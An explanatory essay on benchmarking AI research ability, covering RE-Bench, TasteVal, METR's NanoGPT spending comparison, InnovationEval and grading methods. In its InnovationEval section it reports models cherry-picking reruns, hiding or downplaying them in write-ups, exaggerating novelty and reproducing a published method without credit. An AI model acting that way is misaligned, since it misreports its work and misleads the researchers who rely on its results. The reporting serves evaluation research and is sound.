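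A short limit also tends to cut off the most original ideas. Research that Gerwig and colleagues cite found that people produce more ideas at the start of a task, but that originality rises as they go on. Suppose each of a person's first four uses for a brick has a 5% chance of being rare, and each of the next four has a 25% chance. The expected number of rare uses is 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 after four answers and 0.2 + 4 × 0.25 = 1.2 after eight, so doubling the length of the list makes the expected number six times as high. If the limit stops most people at four answers, anyone who writes fast enough to reach the later ones will look unusually original.

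Said-Metwaly and colleagues combined 57 results from 12 studies that compared a short time limit with a longer one or none. People with more time scored 0.81 standard deviations higher on average, a large effect. The effect on originality was 0.89. The estimates for fluency (1.02) and flexibility (0.74) were about as large but too uncertain to be statistically significant, so the results do not show that extra time helps originality more than fluency or flexibility.

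The true effect could be much smaller. Said-Metwaly and colleagues rated seven of the studies weak, five moderate and none strong. The average effect was 0.55 in American studies but 2.40 in the two from elsewhere. Some of the gain in originality may also come from the fluency problem, because five studies counted unique answers.

The time limit can also change how closely creativity scores correlate with intelligence scores. Gerwig and colleagues describe a study in which divergent thinking correlated more strongly with intelligence when people had about two minutes for each task than when they had about eight. Mental speed accounted for the difference, because it affected scores on both kinds of test when time was short.

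In that study, the instructions asked for many ideas, or for many varied ones. Later research suggests that the stronger link at two minutes does not appear when people are asked to be creative and scored on the quality of their ideas. In *Are Speedy Brains Needed when Divergent Thinking is Speeded—or Unspeeded?*, Forthmann, Lips and colleagues (2018) gave 109 people two two-minute tasks, two eight-minute tasks and a set of processing speed tests. Being creative on request may take time. In a second meta-analysis, Said-Metwaly and colleagues found that explicit instructions to be creative raised originality by 1.84 standard deviations in untimed tests. In timed tests, the estimate was 0.49 and not statistically significant.

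Gerwig and colleagues compared studies and found that the time limit had no significant effect on the correlation between intelligence and divergent thinking, whichever instructions people received. This is limited evidence, because studies with different time limits also differ in their tasks and participants. Comparing two limits within one study avoids this problem, but few researchers have done so.

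Corazza and Lubart (2020), in *Intelligence and Creativity*, suggest organising such findings by whether the time and the range of possible solutions in a situation are each tight or loose. Intelligence is useful when both are tight, and creativity may even get in the way, while creativity has the most room when both are loose. The scheme is theoretical, not an experimental result, but it implies that a research problem may test a different mix of abilities with a two-hour limit than with a forty-hour limit.

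### Why the leader changed in RE-Bench

In one early comparison of AI agents with experts, the winner depended on how much time they had. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) contains seven environments, each with an open-ended problem in machine-learning engineering. Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts, about ten per environment.

The problems used different units, so Wijk and colleagues converted the results to normalised scores, on which the starting solution scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1. In outline,

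normalised score = (result − starting result) / (reference result − starting result).

The experts scored above zero in 82% of their attempts and matched or beat the reference solution in 24%. Eight hours was therefore enough for most experts to make progress, but most still had room to improve.

Agents are cheap to run repeatedly, so Wijk and colleagues used best-of-k, which means making k separate attempts and keeping the best. An agent with eight hours could make one long attempt or several short ones. With a total of two hours per environment, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. These results are for the public models of 2024, and newer models have since saturated the benchmark.

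The agents probably led at two hours because they can start writing and testing code within minutes, while a person has to read the problem and get used to the environment. Repeated attempts then helped the agents less and less. Suppose that a half-hour run has an 80% chance of scoring 0.2 and a 20% chance of scoring 0.6. These numbers are invented. The expected best score from k runs is

0.6 − 0.4 × 0.8^k.

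Four runs take two hours and give an expected best score of 0.44. Sixteen runs take eight hours and give 0.59, and 64 runs take 32 hours and give 0.60. The last 24 hours add only 0.01 because no run can score above 0.6. An expert has no such cap because their later work can build on their earlier work.

The human result at 32 hours, however, is the best of four eight-hour attempts, so it does not show what one expert could do with 32 hours. Different experts bring different knowledge, while repeated runs of one agent start from the same knowledge. Some of the experts' advantage at 32 hours may therefore have come from their varied knowledge rather than from working longer.

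### Hours, tokens and money

People and agents can use very different amounts of other resources in the same number of hours. Testers can limit at least five things:

| Budget | What it counts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | Everything from start to finish, including nights and waiting | How many people, agents or processors work at once |
| Active human hours | Time a person spends working | Experiments that run overnight, and ideas that come during breaks |
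| GPU hours | Time that graphics processors spend on experiments | How much thought goes into each experiment |
| Tokens | The pieces of text a model reads and writes, including its reasoning | Differences in price and quality between models |
| Money | Wages, model use and computing | Changes in prices, and waiting time |

Someone who works from nine to five, Monday to Friday, uses 40 active hours but 104 hours of wall-clock time. The difference can matter because people sometimes solve a problem after setting it aside. A meta-analysis, *Does incubation enhance problem solving?* (2009), found that such breaks help, especially on divergent thinking tasks. People can benefit from breaks when only their active hours are limited, but mostly not in a single eight-hour session. An agent gains nothing from a pause unless it keeps working in the meantime.

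TasteVal allows 40 GPU hours and 120 hours of wall-clock time. GPU hours are used only while the processor is busy, so thinking between experiments uses only wall-clock time. The median expert worked for 67 hours and the median model run lasted 48 hours. No expert reached the wall-clock limit, and only 1.3% of model runs did. The test therefore limits experiments much more than thinking, and in this respect it resembles the untimed tests that Wallach and Kogan wanted.

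GPU time is also a small part of the cost of the experts' attempts. Jaffe and Sherburn price the GPU at $2.50 an hour, so 40 hours cost $100. An average expert attempt cost $9,123, mostly in salary, while an average run by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $282. Jaffe and Sherburn note that the models might have done much better with the same dollar budget as the experts.

The number of tokens the model used also affected the results. Jaffe and Sherburn ran an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, at several levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it acts. With the same limit on GPU hours, its compute multiplier was 0.58 at low effort, 0.97 at medium effort and 1.29 at maximum effort. They also tried a scaffold that did not let the model sit idle until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. This seemed to help further, by a factor of 1.38, but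 the 95% interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes 1, which would mean no improvement.

Two budgets with the same number of GPU hours can allow different kinds of research. A researcher with one GPU for 40 hours can learn from each experiment before designing the next, while a researcher with 40 GPUs for one hour has time for far fewer rounds of learning. TasteVal uses one GPU and runs one experiment at a time, so a high compute multiplier means saving time on the same hardware, not necessarily needing fewer GPUs.

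### Comparing people and agents by spending

Wages, tokens and processor time can all be measured in money. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, used this common scale to define an agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent and a human would make the same amount of progress on a problem. The agent makes more progress on smaller budgets, and the human does on larger ones. If A(x) is the agent's improvement after spending x dollars and H(x) is the human's, the horizon is the x at which A(x) = H(x).

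METR applied the idea to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of performance as quickly as possible on eight H100 processors. Contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by April 2026. Because people have already spent two years looking for improvements, the contest is a harder test of an agent than a new problem where easy gains remain.

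To estimate H(x), METR needed to know how much human work an improvement takes. Two leading contributors recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that together produced a 9.8% speedup, or about 14 hours for each 1%. A language model estimated the work behind every record from the code and discussions, and its estimates came to 10 hours for each 1%. It underestimated the effort on the six records that METR could check, so METR multiplied its estimates by 1.58, giving about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, each 1% comes to $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

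METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each, starting from a record of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026. Training times vary by chance, so METR reran the solutions that appeared faster. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, so their horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest, and by that point it had achieved a speedup of 3,300 / 2,500, or about 1.3%. METR estimates that the whole contest had taken about $250,000 of human labour, so the agents' contribution was small.

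These figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human progress:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The two models' ranking reverses at the lowest assumption. The horizons vary so much because the agents' progress levelled off. Once an agent stops improving, its horizon is roughly its final speedup multiplied by the human cost of each 1% gained. Opus 4.8 ended with a speedup of about 1.5%, so at $2,500 per 1% its horizon is at most about $3,750, however cheaply it got there. For the same reason, METR doubts that a more efficient scaffold would change the horizon much, even though experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs.

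The human estimate covers only labour, while the agents' costs include computing. This difference favours the humans, but only slightly in this case. The two contributors said they had each spent $3,000–4,000 on processors across 25 records between them, or roughly $240–320 per record. Labour for one of the records they described cost about $3,600 at METR's assumed wage.

METR also suggests why agents lead at small budgets and fall behind at large ones, as they did in RE-Bench. It compares research to picking apples. If agents can reach only the lower branches, they pick those apples quickly and then run out, and paying for a second agent does not double the harvest. People work more slowly but can reach higher. On this view, extra money helps an agent only until it has found the kinds of improvement it can find.

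The measure stops working once an agent stays ahead at every budget, because the two curves no longer cross. This may already have happened on some problems. Jaffe and Sherburn plotted scores against spending on four TasteVal tasks and found that Opus 5.5 consistently did better than the experts at lower cost, so it had no well-defined expenditure horizon within the budgets they observed.

The two findings are compatible. The Decoder points out that METR's comparison leaves out newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Opus 5.5 is newer still. TasteVal's problems were also new, whereas NanoGPT's contestants, some of them using AI, had already found many of the easier improvements. An agent may beat an expert on a new problem for little money but add little to one that people have worked on for years.

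### Cutting a run short and setting a deadline

Forty-hour runs are expensive. Jaffe and Sherburn checked whether shorter ones give the same results by cutting off every run, including the experts', at points between 5 and 40 GPU hours. They kept only the submissions scored by each point and recalculated the compute multipliers. The models' ranking at 5 hours had a correlation of 0.94 with their ranking at 40 hours, where 1 means an identical order. The correlation was at least 0.97 from 10 hours onward and 1.0 from 30 hours onward.

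These correlations are less impressive than they look. The models spanned three years of progress and their multipliers ranged from about 0.03 to 2.3, so almost any reasonable test would put most of them in roughly the right order. A test can also misorder many closely matched models and still produce a high correlation. In a hypothetical ranking of 16 models, swapping first with second, third with fourth, and so on would leave a Spearman correlation of 0.98. The leading models' multipliers are better evidence that the exact cut-off matters little. The multiplier for Opus 5.5, for example, stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 from 10 hours onwards.

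The estimated rate of progress was less stable. With shorter budgets, the compute multiplier appeared to double more slowly. The models' final scores relative to the experts, which don't account for speed, appeared to double faster, every 10.5 months at 5 hours compared with every 14.6 months at 40. These estimates are very uncertain, but newer models seem to make better use of a long run. Only 21% of GPT-5's runs improved their chosen submission after 30 GPU hours, compared with 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's, a difference that a five-hour test would not show.

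Cutting off a forty-hour run at five hours also differs from setting a five-hour limit, because people and agents plan for the limit they expect. Suppose a researcher can choose between two plans. Plan A gains one point an hour from the start. Plan B takes ten hours of preparation and then gains two points an hour.

| Time | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 5 points | 0 points |
| 20 hours | 20 points | 20 points |
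| 40 hours | 40 points | 60 points |

A good researcher with forty hours chooses B and has no results after five hours. With a five-hour deadline, the same researcher would choose A and score 5. Scoring the forty-hour attempt at five hours would therefore make a sensible planner look worse than someone who rushed.

TasteVal's Researchers knew that they had 40 GPU hours, could check how many they had used and had to use them all. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much scores varied between identical runs, so that they could later ignore improvements too small to trust. That experiment is worth running with 40 hours but might not be with only five. The truncation analysis shows that the models' order would have been similar if Jaffe and Sherburn had stopped the same runs early, but it does not show what the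 models or experts would have done with a shorter deadline.

The same problem affects RE-Bench's two-hour comparison. Every human attempt lasted eight hours, so the experts' two-hour scores come from partway through. But the agents made attempts with various time limits. Experts who knew they had only two hours might have skipped some preparation and submitted a quick improvement, which would have narrowed the agents' fourfold lead.

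Removing a deadline can also change how people work. In the studies that Said-Metwaly and colleagues combined, a longer fixed limit raised fluency by 2.25 standard deviations compared with a short one, while no limit raised it by 0.10. Few studies used a longer fixed limit, so the difference may not be reliable. But people who can leave whenever they like may stop once they run out of easy ideas. Agents often stop early too, so METR's scaffold prompted them to continue. To separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of less time, testers could randomly assign people and agents to five-hour or forty-hour limits, tell them which they had, and compare scores under the two limits at five hours.

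## Which parts of research a test task contains

A test with a forty-hour limit needs problems that someone can finish in that time and that a program or a judge can grade. Much of an AI researcher's work does not fit those conditions, such as keeping clusters of processors running and debating whether a small-scale result will hold for a larger model. A good score is evidence only about the parts of the job that the test includes.

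### Epoch AI's list of research tasks

Economists who study automation usually break jobs into tasks. For the United States they use O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 occupations, but its entries for computer scientists are as broad as "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, proposes a finer list for AI research, with more than sixty tasks in six categories that follow the research cycle at a leading AI company. Epoch AI split a task further whenever AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times.

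One category covers running things, which includes watching training runs for problems, keeping hardware working and keeping models available to users. The table compares some of the work Epoch AI describes with RE-Bench and TasteVal.

| Work at an AI company | In RE-Bench | In TasteVal |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code for experiments | Yes | The Coder does it |
| Deciding which experiment to run next | Yes | Yes |
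| Watching runs and stepping in when they go wrong | On a small scale | On a small scale |
| Keeping a large cluster healthy | No | No |
| Keeping a model available to the public | No | No |
| Coordinating several projects at once | No | No |

Both benchmarks cover a small part of the list, but the number of tasks is a poor guide to the amount of work. Two tasks out of sixty, such as writing code and choosing experiments, are 3% of the list but could take up half of a researcher's week. The list also describes how people work now, and Epoch AI notes that AI systems may not need to write memos summarising their findings if they can communicate in other ways.

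Epoch AI rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does it with little or no human involvement. These ratings are subjective, but they cover work that hasn't been measured. Without a list that includes such work, forecasters risk extrapolating from whatever is easiest to measure, which Epoch AI calls streetlighting.

The easily measured tasks are also the ones that companies have started to hand to AI agents. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026), AI agents write code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they test their own ideas, but people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

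### Why automatic scoring favours a fixed metric

A program can rank submissions only if someone has already decided what counts as better, so a test with a fixed metric leaves out the work of making that decision. In ordinary research, this work is often part of the problem. A team that wants a more honest chatbot has to work out how to measure honesty before it can improve the chatbot, and may change the measure after seeing which answers score well.

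Automatic scoring also favours problems with quick and precise feedback. Jaffe and Sherburn required every TasteVal task to have a continuous score that could go well above expert performance. An expert with one H100 also had to be able to do far better than a weak starting solution within 40 hours of processor time. Scoring usually takes under ten minutes and adds little noise. Tasks were also meant to be realistic, diverse and new enough that no solution exists online.

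Quick feedback probably helps agents in particular. A 40-hour task allows 40 rounds of one-hour experiments but only four rounds of ten-hour experiments. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, suggest that agents do best where they can hill-climb, trying cheap changes and keeping those that help. They expect agents to be good at improving prompts and scaffolds, but less good at improving pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a language model, because it is expensive to test whether a change works at scale. The features that make a problem easy to score may therefore also make it easy for agents. If so, benchmarks overstate how well agents would do on the rest of the list.

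Optimising a fixed metric is still valuable work. Cunningham and Shetty cite AlphaEvolve, a Google coding agent that sped up an important piece of software for training Gemini models by 23%. It also recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity through better scheduling.

### How TasteVal separates ideas from code

TasteVal divides its data into training, validation and test sets. The Researcher can study the training and validation data but never sees the test data. The Coder scores every submission on the validation and test sets but tells the Researcher only the validation score. The final result is the official submission's test score, so a Researcher gains nothing by fitting quirks of the validation data.

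Jaffe and Sherburn also had to stop the Coder from contributing ideas, so it may not fill important gaps in a description, run extra experiments or explain the results. Two monitors, both running on Claude Opus 4.8, enforce the arrangement. One rejects descriptions that contain code or leave research decisions to the Coder, and its decisions matched Jaffe and Sherburn's on all 30 trial descriptions. The other rejects reports that contain test scores or advice. To find out whether an experiment is stuck, a Researcher can ask another model, the Liaison, which reads the Coder's transcript and replies without giving advice.

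The eight tasks involve text or images, and each took about 30 hours to design and build. Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed trial runs by agents, tried to cheat the scoring, and had a person attempt each task. Because the tasks are private, other researchers cannot check how well they represent AI research.

### Choosing text in nine languages

Jaffe and Sherburn published the instructions for one task that they left out of the benchmark. The Researcher gets about five billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and selects 500 million of them to train a small language model with 33.5 million parameters. The pool includes news and encyclopedia articles, but also cookie notices, spam and machine translations. It contains 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu.

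The score is the model's average loss on high-quality text in the nine languages:

score = (L₁ + L₂ + … + L₉) / 9.

Each L is the loss in one language, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, so a lower score is better. Every language counts equally, so cutting the Zulu loss by 0.9 improves the score as much as cutting the loss in all nine languages by 0.1.

This makes the scarce languages important. An equal share for each language would be about 55.5 million tokens, so the model would train on all the Zulu text between four and five times. A model usually learns less from each repetition, so the Researcher has to judge when another pass over the Zulu text would help less than new text in another language. The Researcher also has to decide how strictly to filter, because removing bad pages makes the training text more like the test text but leaves even less Zulu to learn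 from.

The rules allow the Researcher to delete words or lines, reorder documents and use existing models to rate them, but not to translate documents or generate new ones. The architecture and training program are fixed, apart from settings such as the learning rate.

In a sample exchange, the Researcher first asks for a baseline with equal shares and no filtering. The description includes how to repeat the Zulu and Basque text when it runs out. Without that instruction, the Coder should have marked the experiment as failed rather than choose a method. The Researcher also asks for the loss in each language, which would later show whether a filter had lowered the loss for German but raised it for Zulu.

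The task therefore requires a good deal of judgement about experiments, but the Researcher does not have to ask whether data selection is the best way to improve a multilingual model, or whether the best mixture for a tiny model would also work for a model a thousand times larger.

### Combining the roles and hiding the metric

Separating the Researcher from the Coder could hold models back, because the Researcher never sees the code. Jaffe and Sherburn checked this by having Claude Opus 4.8 do both jobs as a single agent. Its compute multiplier was 0.80 this way and 0.84 with the roles separated, a ratio of 1.05 (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.67). The single agent did about three times as many training runs, scored its work about half as often, and cost about half as much. It was also slightly more likely to act on random variation in the validation score.

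The result is reassuring for Opus 4.8, although the interval includes sizeable effects in either direction. It is less informative about other Researchers, because Opus 4.8 was instructing another copy of itself.

Jaffe and Sherburn also made "messy" versions of four tasks, in which the Researcher knew that a hidden score existed but not how the Coder computed it. The Researcher had no validation data or validation scores either.

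| Model | Multiplier with the metric | Multiplier without it | Share kept (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 | 49% (19–104%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 | 40% (13–110%) |

Hiding the metric roughly halved the multipliers. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and both intervals include 100% (no drop).

The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because only the experts had the metric. If experts without it had also needed twice as much compute, Opus 5.0 would still be slightly ahead of them. In almost every run, the models tried to replace the missing metric by building their own evaluation sets. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it expected in the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly held out some of its training data, and scores on that data often predicted the test score poorly. Building a measure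 of progress is itself a research skill, and the normal version of TasteVal does not test it.

### Shallow and deep optimisation

Two submissions can get the same score from very different ideas. METR (2026) sorted the 77 records in the NanoGPT speedrun contest into four levels of depth. A shallow change might be a software upgrade or a new setting. A moderate change adapts a known technique in a way that takes expertise. A deep change is a new idea or one unexpectedly borrowed from another field, and a breakthrough is a new contribution that other researchers widely adopt.

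By March 2026 the contestants had made training 31 times faster. Shallow and moderate changes together accounted for a factor of about 21, and deeper changes for the remaining factor of about 1.5. One shallow change, switching to a newly released software library called FlexAttention, cut training time by 30%. The breakthrough, a new optimiser called Muon (an optimiser is the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training), cut it by 21%. Developers have since used Muon to train much larger models, including Kimi K2. Training times in the contest don't reflect that later use, so by speed alone the library switch was the better contribution.

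METR also noted where each idea came from. Only one of the first 20 records came from an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. Later contestants had fewer good ideas left to import from published research.

Cunningham and Shetty turned the comparison with apple-picking into a formula. If the agents' low branches hold a share λ of the possible improvements, the share still undiscovered is

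λ·e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)·e^(−r_H·x_H),

where x_H and x_A are spending on humans and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find improvements.

Suppose that λ is 0.6, so an agent working alone can find up to 60% of the improvements on a new problem. If people have already found 80% of them, the agent can find up to 60% of the remaining 20%, or 12% of the original total. The agent therefore looks five times as productive on the new problem. In practice the gap could be larger, because the model assumes that people find easy and hard improvements at the same rate.

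Four NanoGPT records credit an AI agent alongside a person, and METR judged all four to be shallow or moderate. Four records are too few to show that agents lack deeper ideas. If a third of recent records are inventions, four picked at random would include none about 20% of the time. METR also does not know how much the human partners guided the agents, or how many failed attempts came before these records.

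Newer models may make deeper changes. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a 2026 LessWrong post, applied METR's scale to a similar contest for training an image classifier. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made most of their gains by shortening the training schedule, which the post classes as a shallow change. It credits Anthropic's newer Fable model with real innovations.

### Whether TasteVal called for invention

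Jaffe and Sherburn looked for new ideas in 540 official submissions, 30 from each of 18 models. Claude Fable 5.0 searched the literature and gave each submission one of four labels. The examples in the table are hypothetical and use the nine-language task.

| Label | Meaning | Possible example | Share of experts' submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | Follows an existing recipe | Equal shares with a better learning rate | 20% |
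| Composed | Combines published parts in a new way | A known quality filter with a known rule for repeating scarce text | 72% |
| Modified | Changes the structure of a published part | The same filter, rebuilt to judge single lines | 8% |
| Invented | Has a structural part that is not in the literature | A new kind of filter | 0% |

None of the 540 submissions was an invention. The models might have proposed inventions and then discarded them, so Jaffe and Sherburn also labelled about 1,600 experiments, including failed and rejected ones, from the best tenth of runs and found no inventions among them.

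Better runs used more ambitious combinations. Most submissions in runs with a compute multiplier below 0.5 were tuned, and most in runs above 0.5 were composed. Before GPT-5.6 Sol, no model had more than one modified submission in 30.

The experts did not invent anything either, so the absence of inventions does not distinguish models from people. There were only about two dozen expert submissions, so the 8% labelled as modified is about two submissions. Even if experts invented something in 5% of their attempts, a sample of that size would contain no inventions more than a quarter of the time.

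The tasks probably did not require invention. Jaffe and Sherburn excluded problems that a similar published solution would score well on unchanged, but not problems that someone could solve by combining several published methods. Each task was also new and started from a weak solution. Under those conditions, NanoGPT's contestants made most of their early progress with imported and adapted ideas. A Researcher with 40 hours would have been unwise to spend them on a risky new method while known ones still gave quick gains.

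A fairer test of invention would give experts and models the best submission anyone has produced and have them improve it. If experts then started to invent and models did not, that would be much better evidence that models lack the ability.

### Metric optimisation or taste

Choosing problems is part of research taste, but a Researcher in TasteVal is given both the problem and the definition of success, so TasteVal doesn't test this. A critic could conclude that it measures skill at optimising a metric, and that "taste" is too grand a name for that skill.

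Some of Jaffe and Sherburn's own observations support the critic. In the transcripts they reviewed, models were worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was significant. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed to see whether an improvement was real, yet its compute multiplier was 1.72. A model can evidently beat the expert baseline while being careless about verifying its results, a part of research that matters a great deal when no hidden test set will catch mistakes.

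But good scores do not seem to come from blind trial and error alone. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the validation scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and from earlier results in the same run. Guessing that the last score would repeat gave an average scaled error of 0.608. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.211, because training and scoring vary randomly. The best models' errors were about halfway between these two figures. Partly foreseeing results is a kind of judgement, even if it concerns only one metric, and it lets a researcher skip some experiments.

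Jaffe and Sherburn are open about most of this. Besides the choice of problems, they list several things that TasteVal leaves out:

- working without a clean measure of progress;
- coordinating with other agents in real time;
- experiments that need more than one processor.

TasteVal rates its own tasks at an average of 7.5 on a 16-point scale of messiness, compared with about 3.7 for an earlier set of METR's tasks. It says the kinds of messiness its tasks lack are among the most important in frontier research. In Messick's terms, TasteVal underrepresents research taste as a whole, even if it measures the experimental part well.

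### Devising a new training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval gives agents a much broader task. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) explains that the agent has to devise a new post-training technique (a way of improving a language model after its initial training), program it, test it and write up the result. The human comparison is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

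Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen the SDPO paper, and they worked without internet access. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time, 75 times as much as in TasteVal. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over a strong existing baseline. But it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar training times. That gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not help.

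Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. If such runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 points above the mean, even if the method has no effect. Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only briefly in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its own. Both models also exaggerated how new their methods were. The hidden test score in TasteVal limits the benefit of such habits, but in ordinary research a colleague has to notice them.

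In TasteVal, Sol's average final score, measured from the weak starting solution, was 92% of the expert baseline's. Its result dropped to 15% in InnovationEval. Both tests score methods with fixed metrics, so the metric alone does not explain the drop. InnovationEval's stronger starting point probably explains some of it, since Sol could no longer make easy gains by importing standard methods.

SDPO is also a demanding comparison, because published methods are mostly the ones that worked. A typical researcher with the same resources might not have found anything as good. The test used only one paper, so the agents may have been unlucky in the topic. The result is good evidence that these two models could not match a successful human invention in this case, but it does not show how they compare with an average researcher.

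Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but they still did not match its results. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas, as well as having them, is still a bottleneck. The newer models' likely familiarity with the paper also shows how quickly this kind of test goes out of date, because each generation of models must be tested on a discovery that is not in its training data.

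### Choosing the question

InnovationEval's agents still did not choose what to study. SnyderBench, a test of research proposals in political science, gives models that choice and grades it separately from the design of the study. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Each model made 15 attempts, and together the models produced more than 260 usable proposals. Hall and Myers gave them examples of good taste in the form of summaries of 22 papers by James Snyder, a leading political economist and Hall's former adviser.

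Doctoral students and AI graders then compared each proposal with a condensed version of one of Snyder's papers, without knowing which was which. They judged which design would answer its research question more convincingly. They also judged which study would teach people more about something important in American politics, assuming nobody knew the answer yet.

Graders preferred GPT-4's designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time. Early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that had not, although such states usually differ in other ways. Almost all the leading models released since January 2026 beat Snyder's papers on design. They had learned to look for natural experiments, in which chance or an arbitrary rule decides who is affected. But graders still found many of the newest models' questions substantially less valuable than Snyder's.

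Part of that split may come from using Snyder's papers as the comparison. Many of them are decades old, and political scientists' standards for causal designs have risen since, so the models were compared with dated designs. The papers are also highly cited, which probably means that they asked unusually good questions. Nobody carried out the proposed studies, so a design could win even if the data it needed did not exist.

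Hall and Myers suggest that the "quality" of a question may not be a stable property that models could learn to produce, because their human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. People might also value a question partly because a person chose it.

Graders can agree poorly even when there is a real difference on average. Suppose every grader prefers Snyder's question 65% of the time, independently and for every pair. Two graders would then agree on 0.65² + 0.35² = 54.5% of pairs, which is the agreement expected by chance given that preference. Such grades could show that models choose worse questions on average, but they could not identify the best of a model's questions.

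Researchers can agree more often under other conditions. For the benchmark of AI safety proposals in *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced researchers discuss their disagreements and then revise their scores. They also kept only judgements the researchers were highly confident in, which left 92 pairs. The 77% estimate for human researchers comes from these pairs. The filter makes taste easier to score, but it removes the close calls, where a researcher with better taste might have the greatest advantage.

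## How open-ended research is graded

A program can score a TasteVal submission because Jaffe and Sherburn chose the metric in advance. Research questions, proposals and finished papers have no such metric, so testers usually ask people to grade them. Psychologists had the same problem when judging poems and collages. They found that people who know a field often agree about which work in it is creative, even when nobody has given them a definition of creativity.

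### The consensual assessment technique

Teresa Amabile, the psychologist who objected to time pressure on creative work, built a method on this agreement in 1982. The consensual assessment technique treats a product as creative to the extent that suitable judges independently agree that it is. In an early study, children made collages from the same paper shapes and artists rated the results. A researcher who follows the method:

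- chooses judges with experience in the field, who need not be famous in it;
- gives them no definition of creativity and no training in how to rate;
- has them work alone, each seeing the products in a different random order;
- asks them to compare the products with one another, not with the best work in the field;
- has them rate other qualities too, such as technical skill, to check whether creativity is a separate judgement.

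Creativity is deliberately left undefined, since judges who share a checklist might agree only because they are all applying it. If judges agree without a checklist and without talking to each other, they are most likely responding to something in the work.

The Spearman–Brown formula, which gives the reliability of a longer test, also works for a panel of judges. The reliability of their average rating is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of judges and r is the reliability of one judge, in practice the average correlation between two judges' ratings. If r is 0.40, 40% of the variation in one judge's ratings is common to all the judges, and 60% comes from that judge's own quirks and mistakes. Averaging four judges' ratings keeps the 40 points of common variation and cuts the other 60 to 15, so the average has a reliability of 40/55, or about 0.73. Reaching a reliability of 0.90 would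 take 14 judges.

The common part may include more than quality. Suppose that 25 of its 40 points reflect the quality of the work and 15 reflect a liking for confident prose that all the judges share. Four judges still have a reliability of 0.73, but quality accounts for only 25/55, or 45%, of the variation in their average rating. More judges would push the reliability towards 1, but the share due to quality would never exceed 25/40, or 62.5%. The liking for confident prose adds construct-irrelevant variance, which cannot be detected from agreement among these judges.

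The choice of judges therefore matters as much as their number. In 2008, James Kaufman, John Baer and two colleagues had 10 experts and 106 novices rate the same 205 poems, and the two groups' ratings correlated at only 0.22. A large crowd can be reliable and still disagree with the experts. By the formula, 100 judges with a single-judge reliability of just 0.13 have a combined reliability of 0.94. Experts also have shared biases. For example, reviewers who all learned the same methods may give low marks to a paper that doesn't use them.

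### Peer review and the NeurIPS experiments

Peer review resembles consensual assessment, but reviewers usually get a list of criteria and often read each other's comments before the final decision. They also agree much less than Amabile's judges typically did. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 48 studies in which reviewers' agreement averaged 0.17, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

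NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, has twice measured how much its decisions depend on who the reviewers are. In 2014 the organisers sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 26% of them. Each committee accepted about 22.5% of papers. Two committees accepting papers at random at that rate would have disagreed on 35% (2 × 0.225 × 0.775), so the real committees did better than chance, but not by much. Each committee rejected more than half of the papers the other accepted, or about 13 of every 100 submissions.

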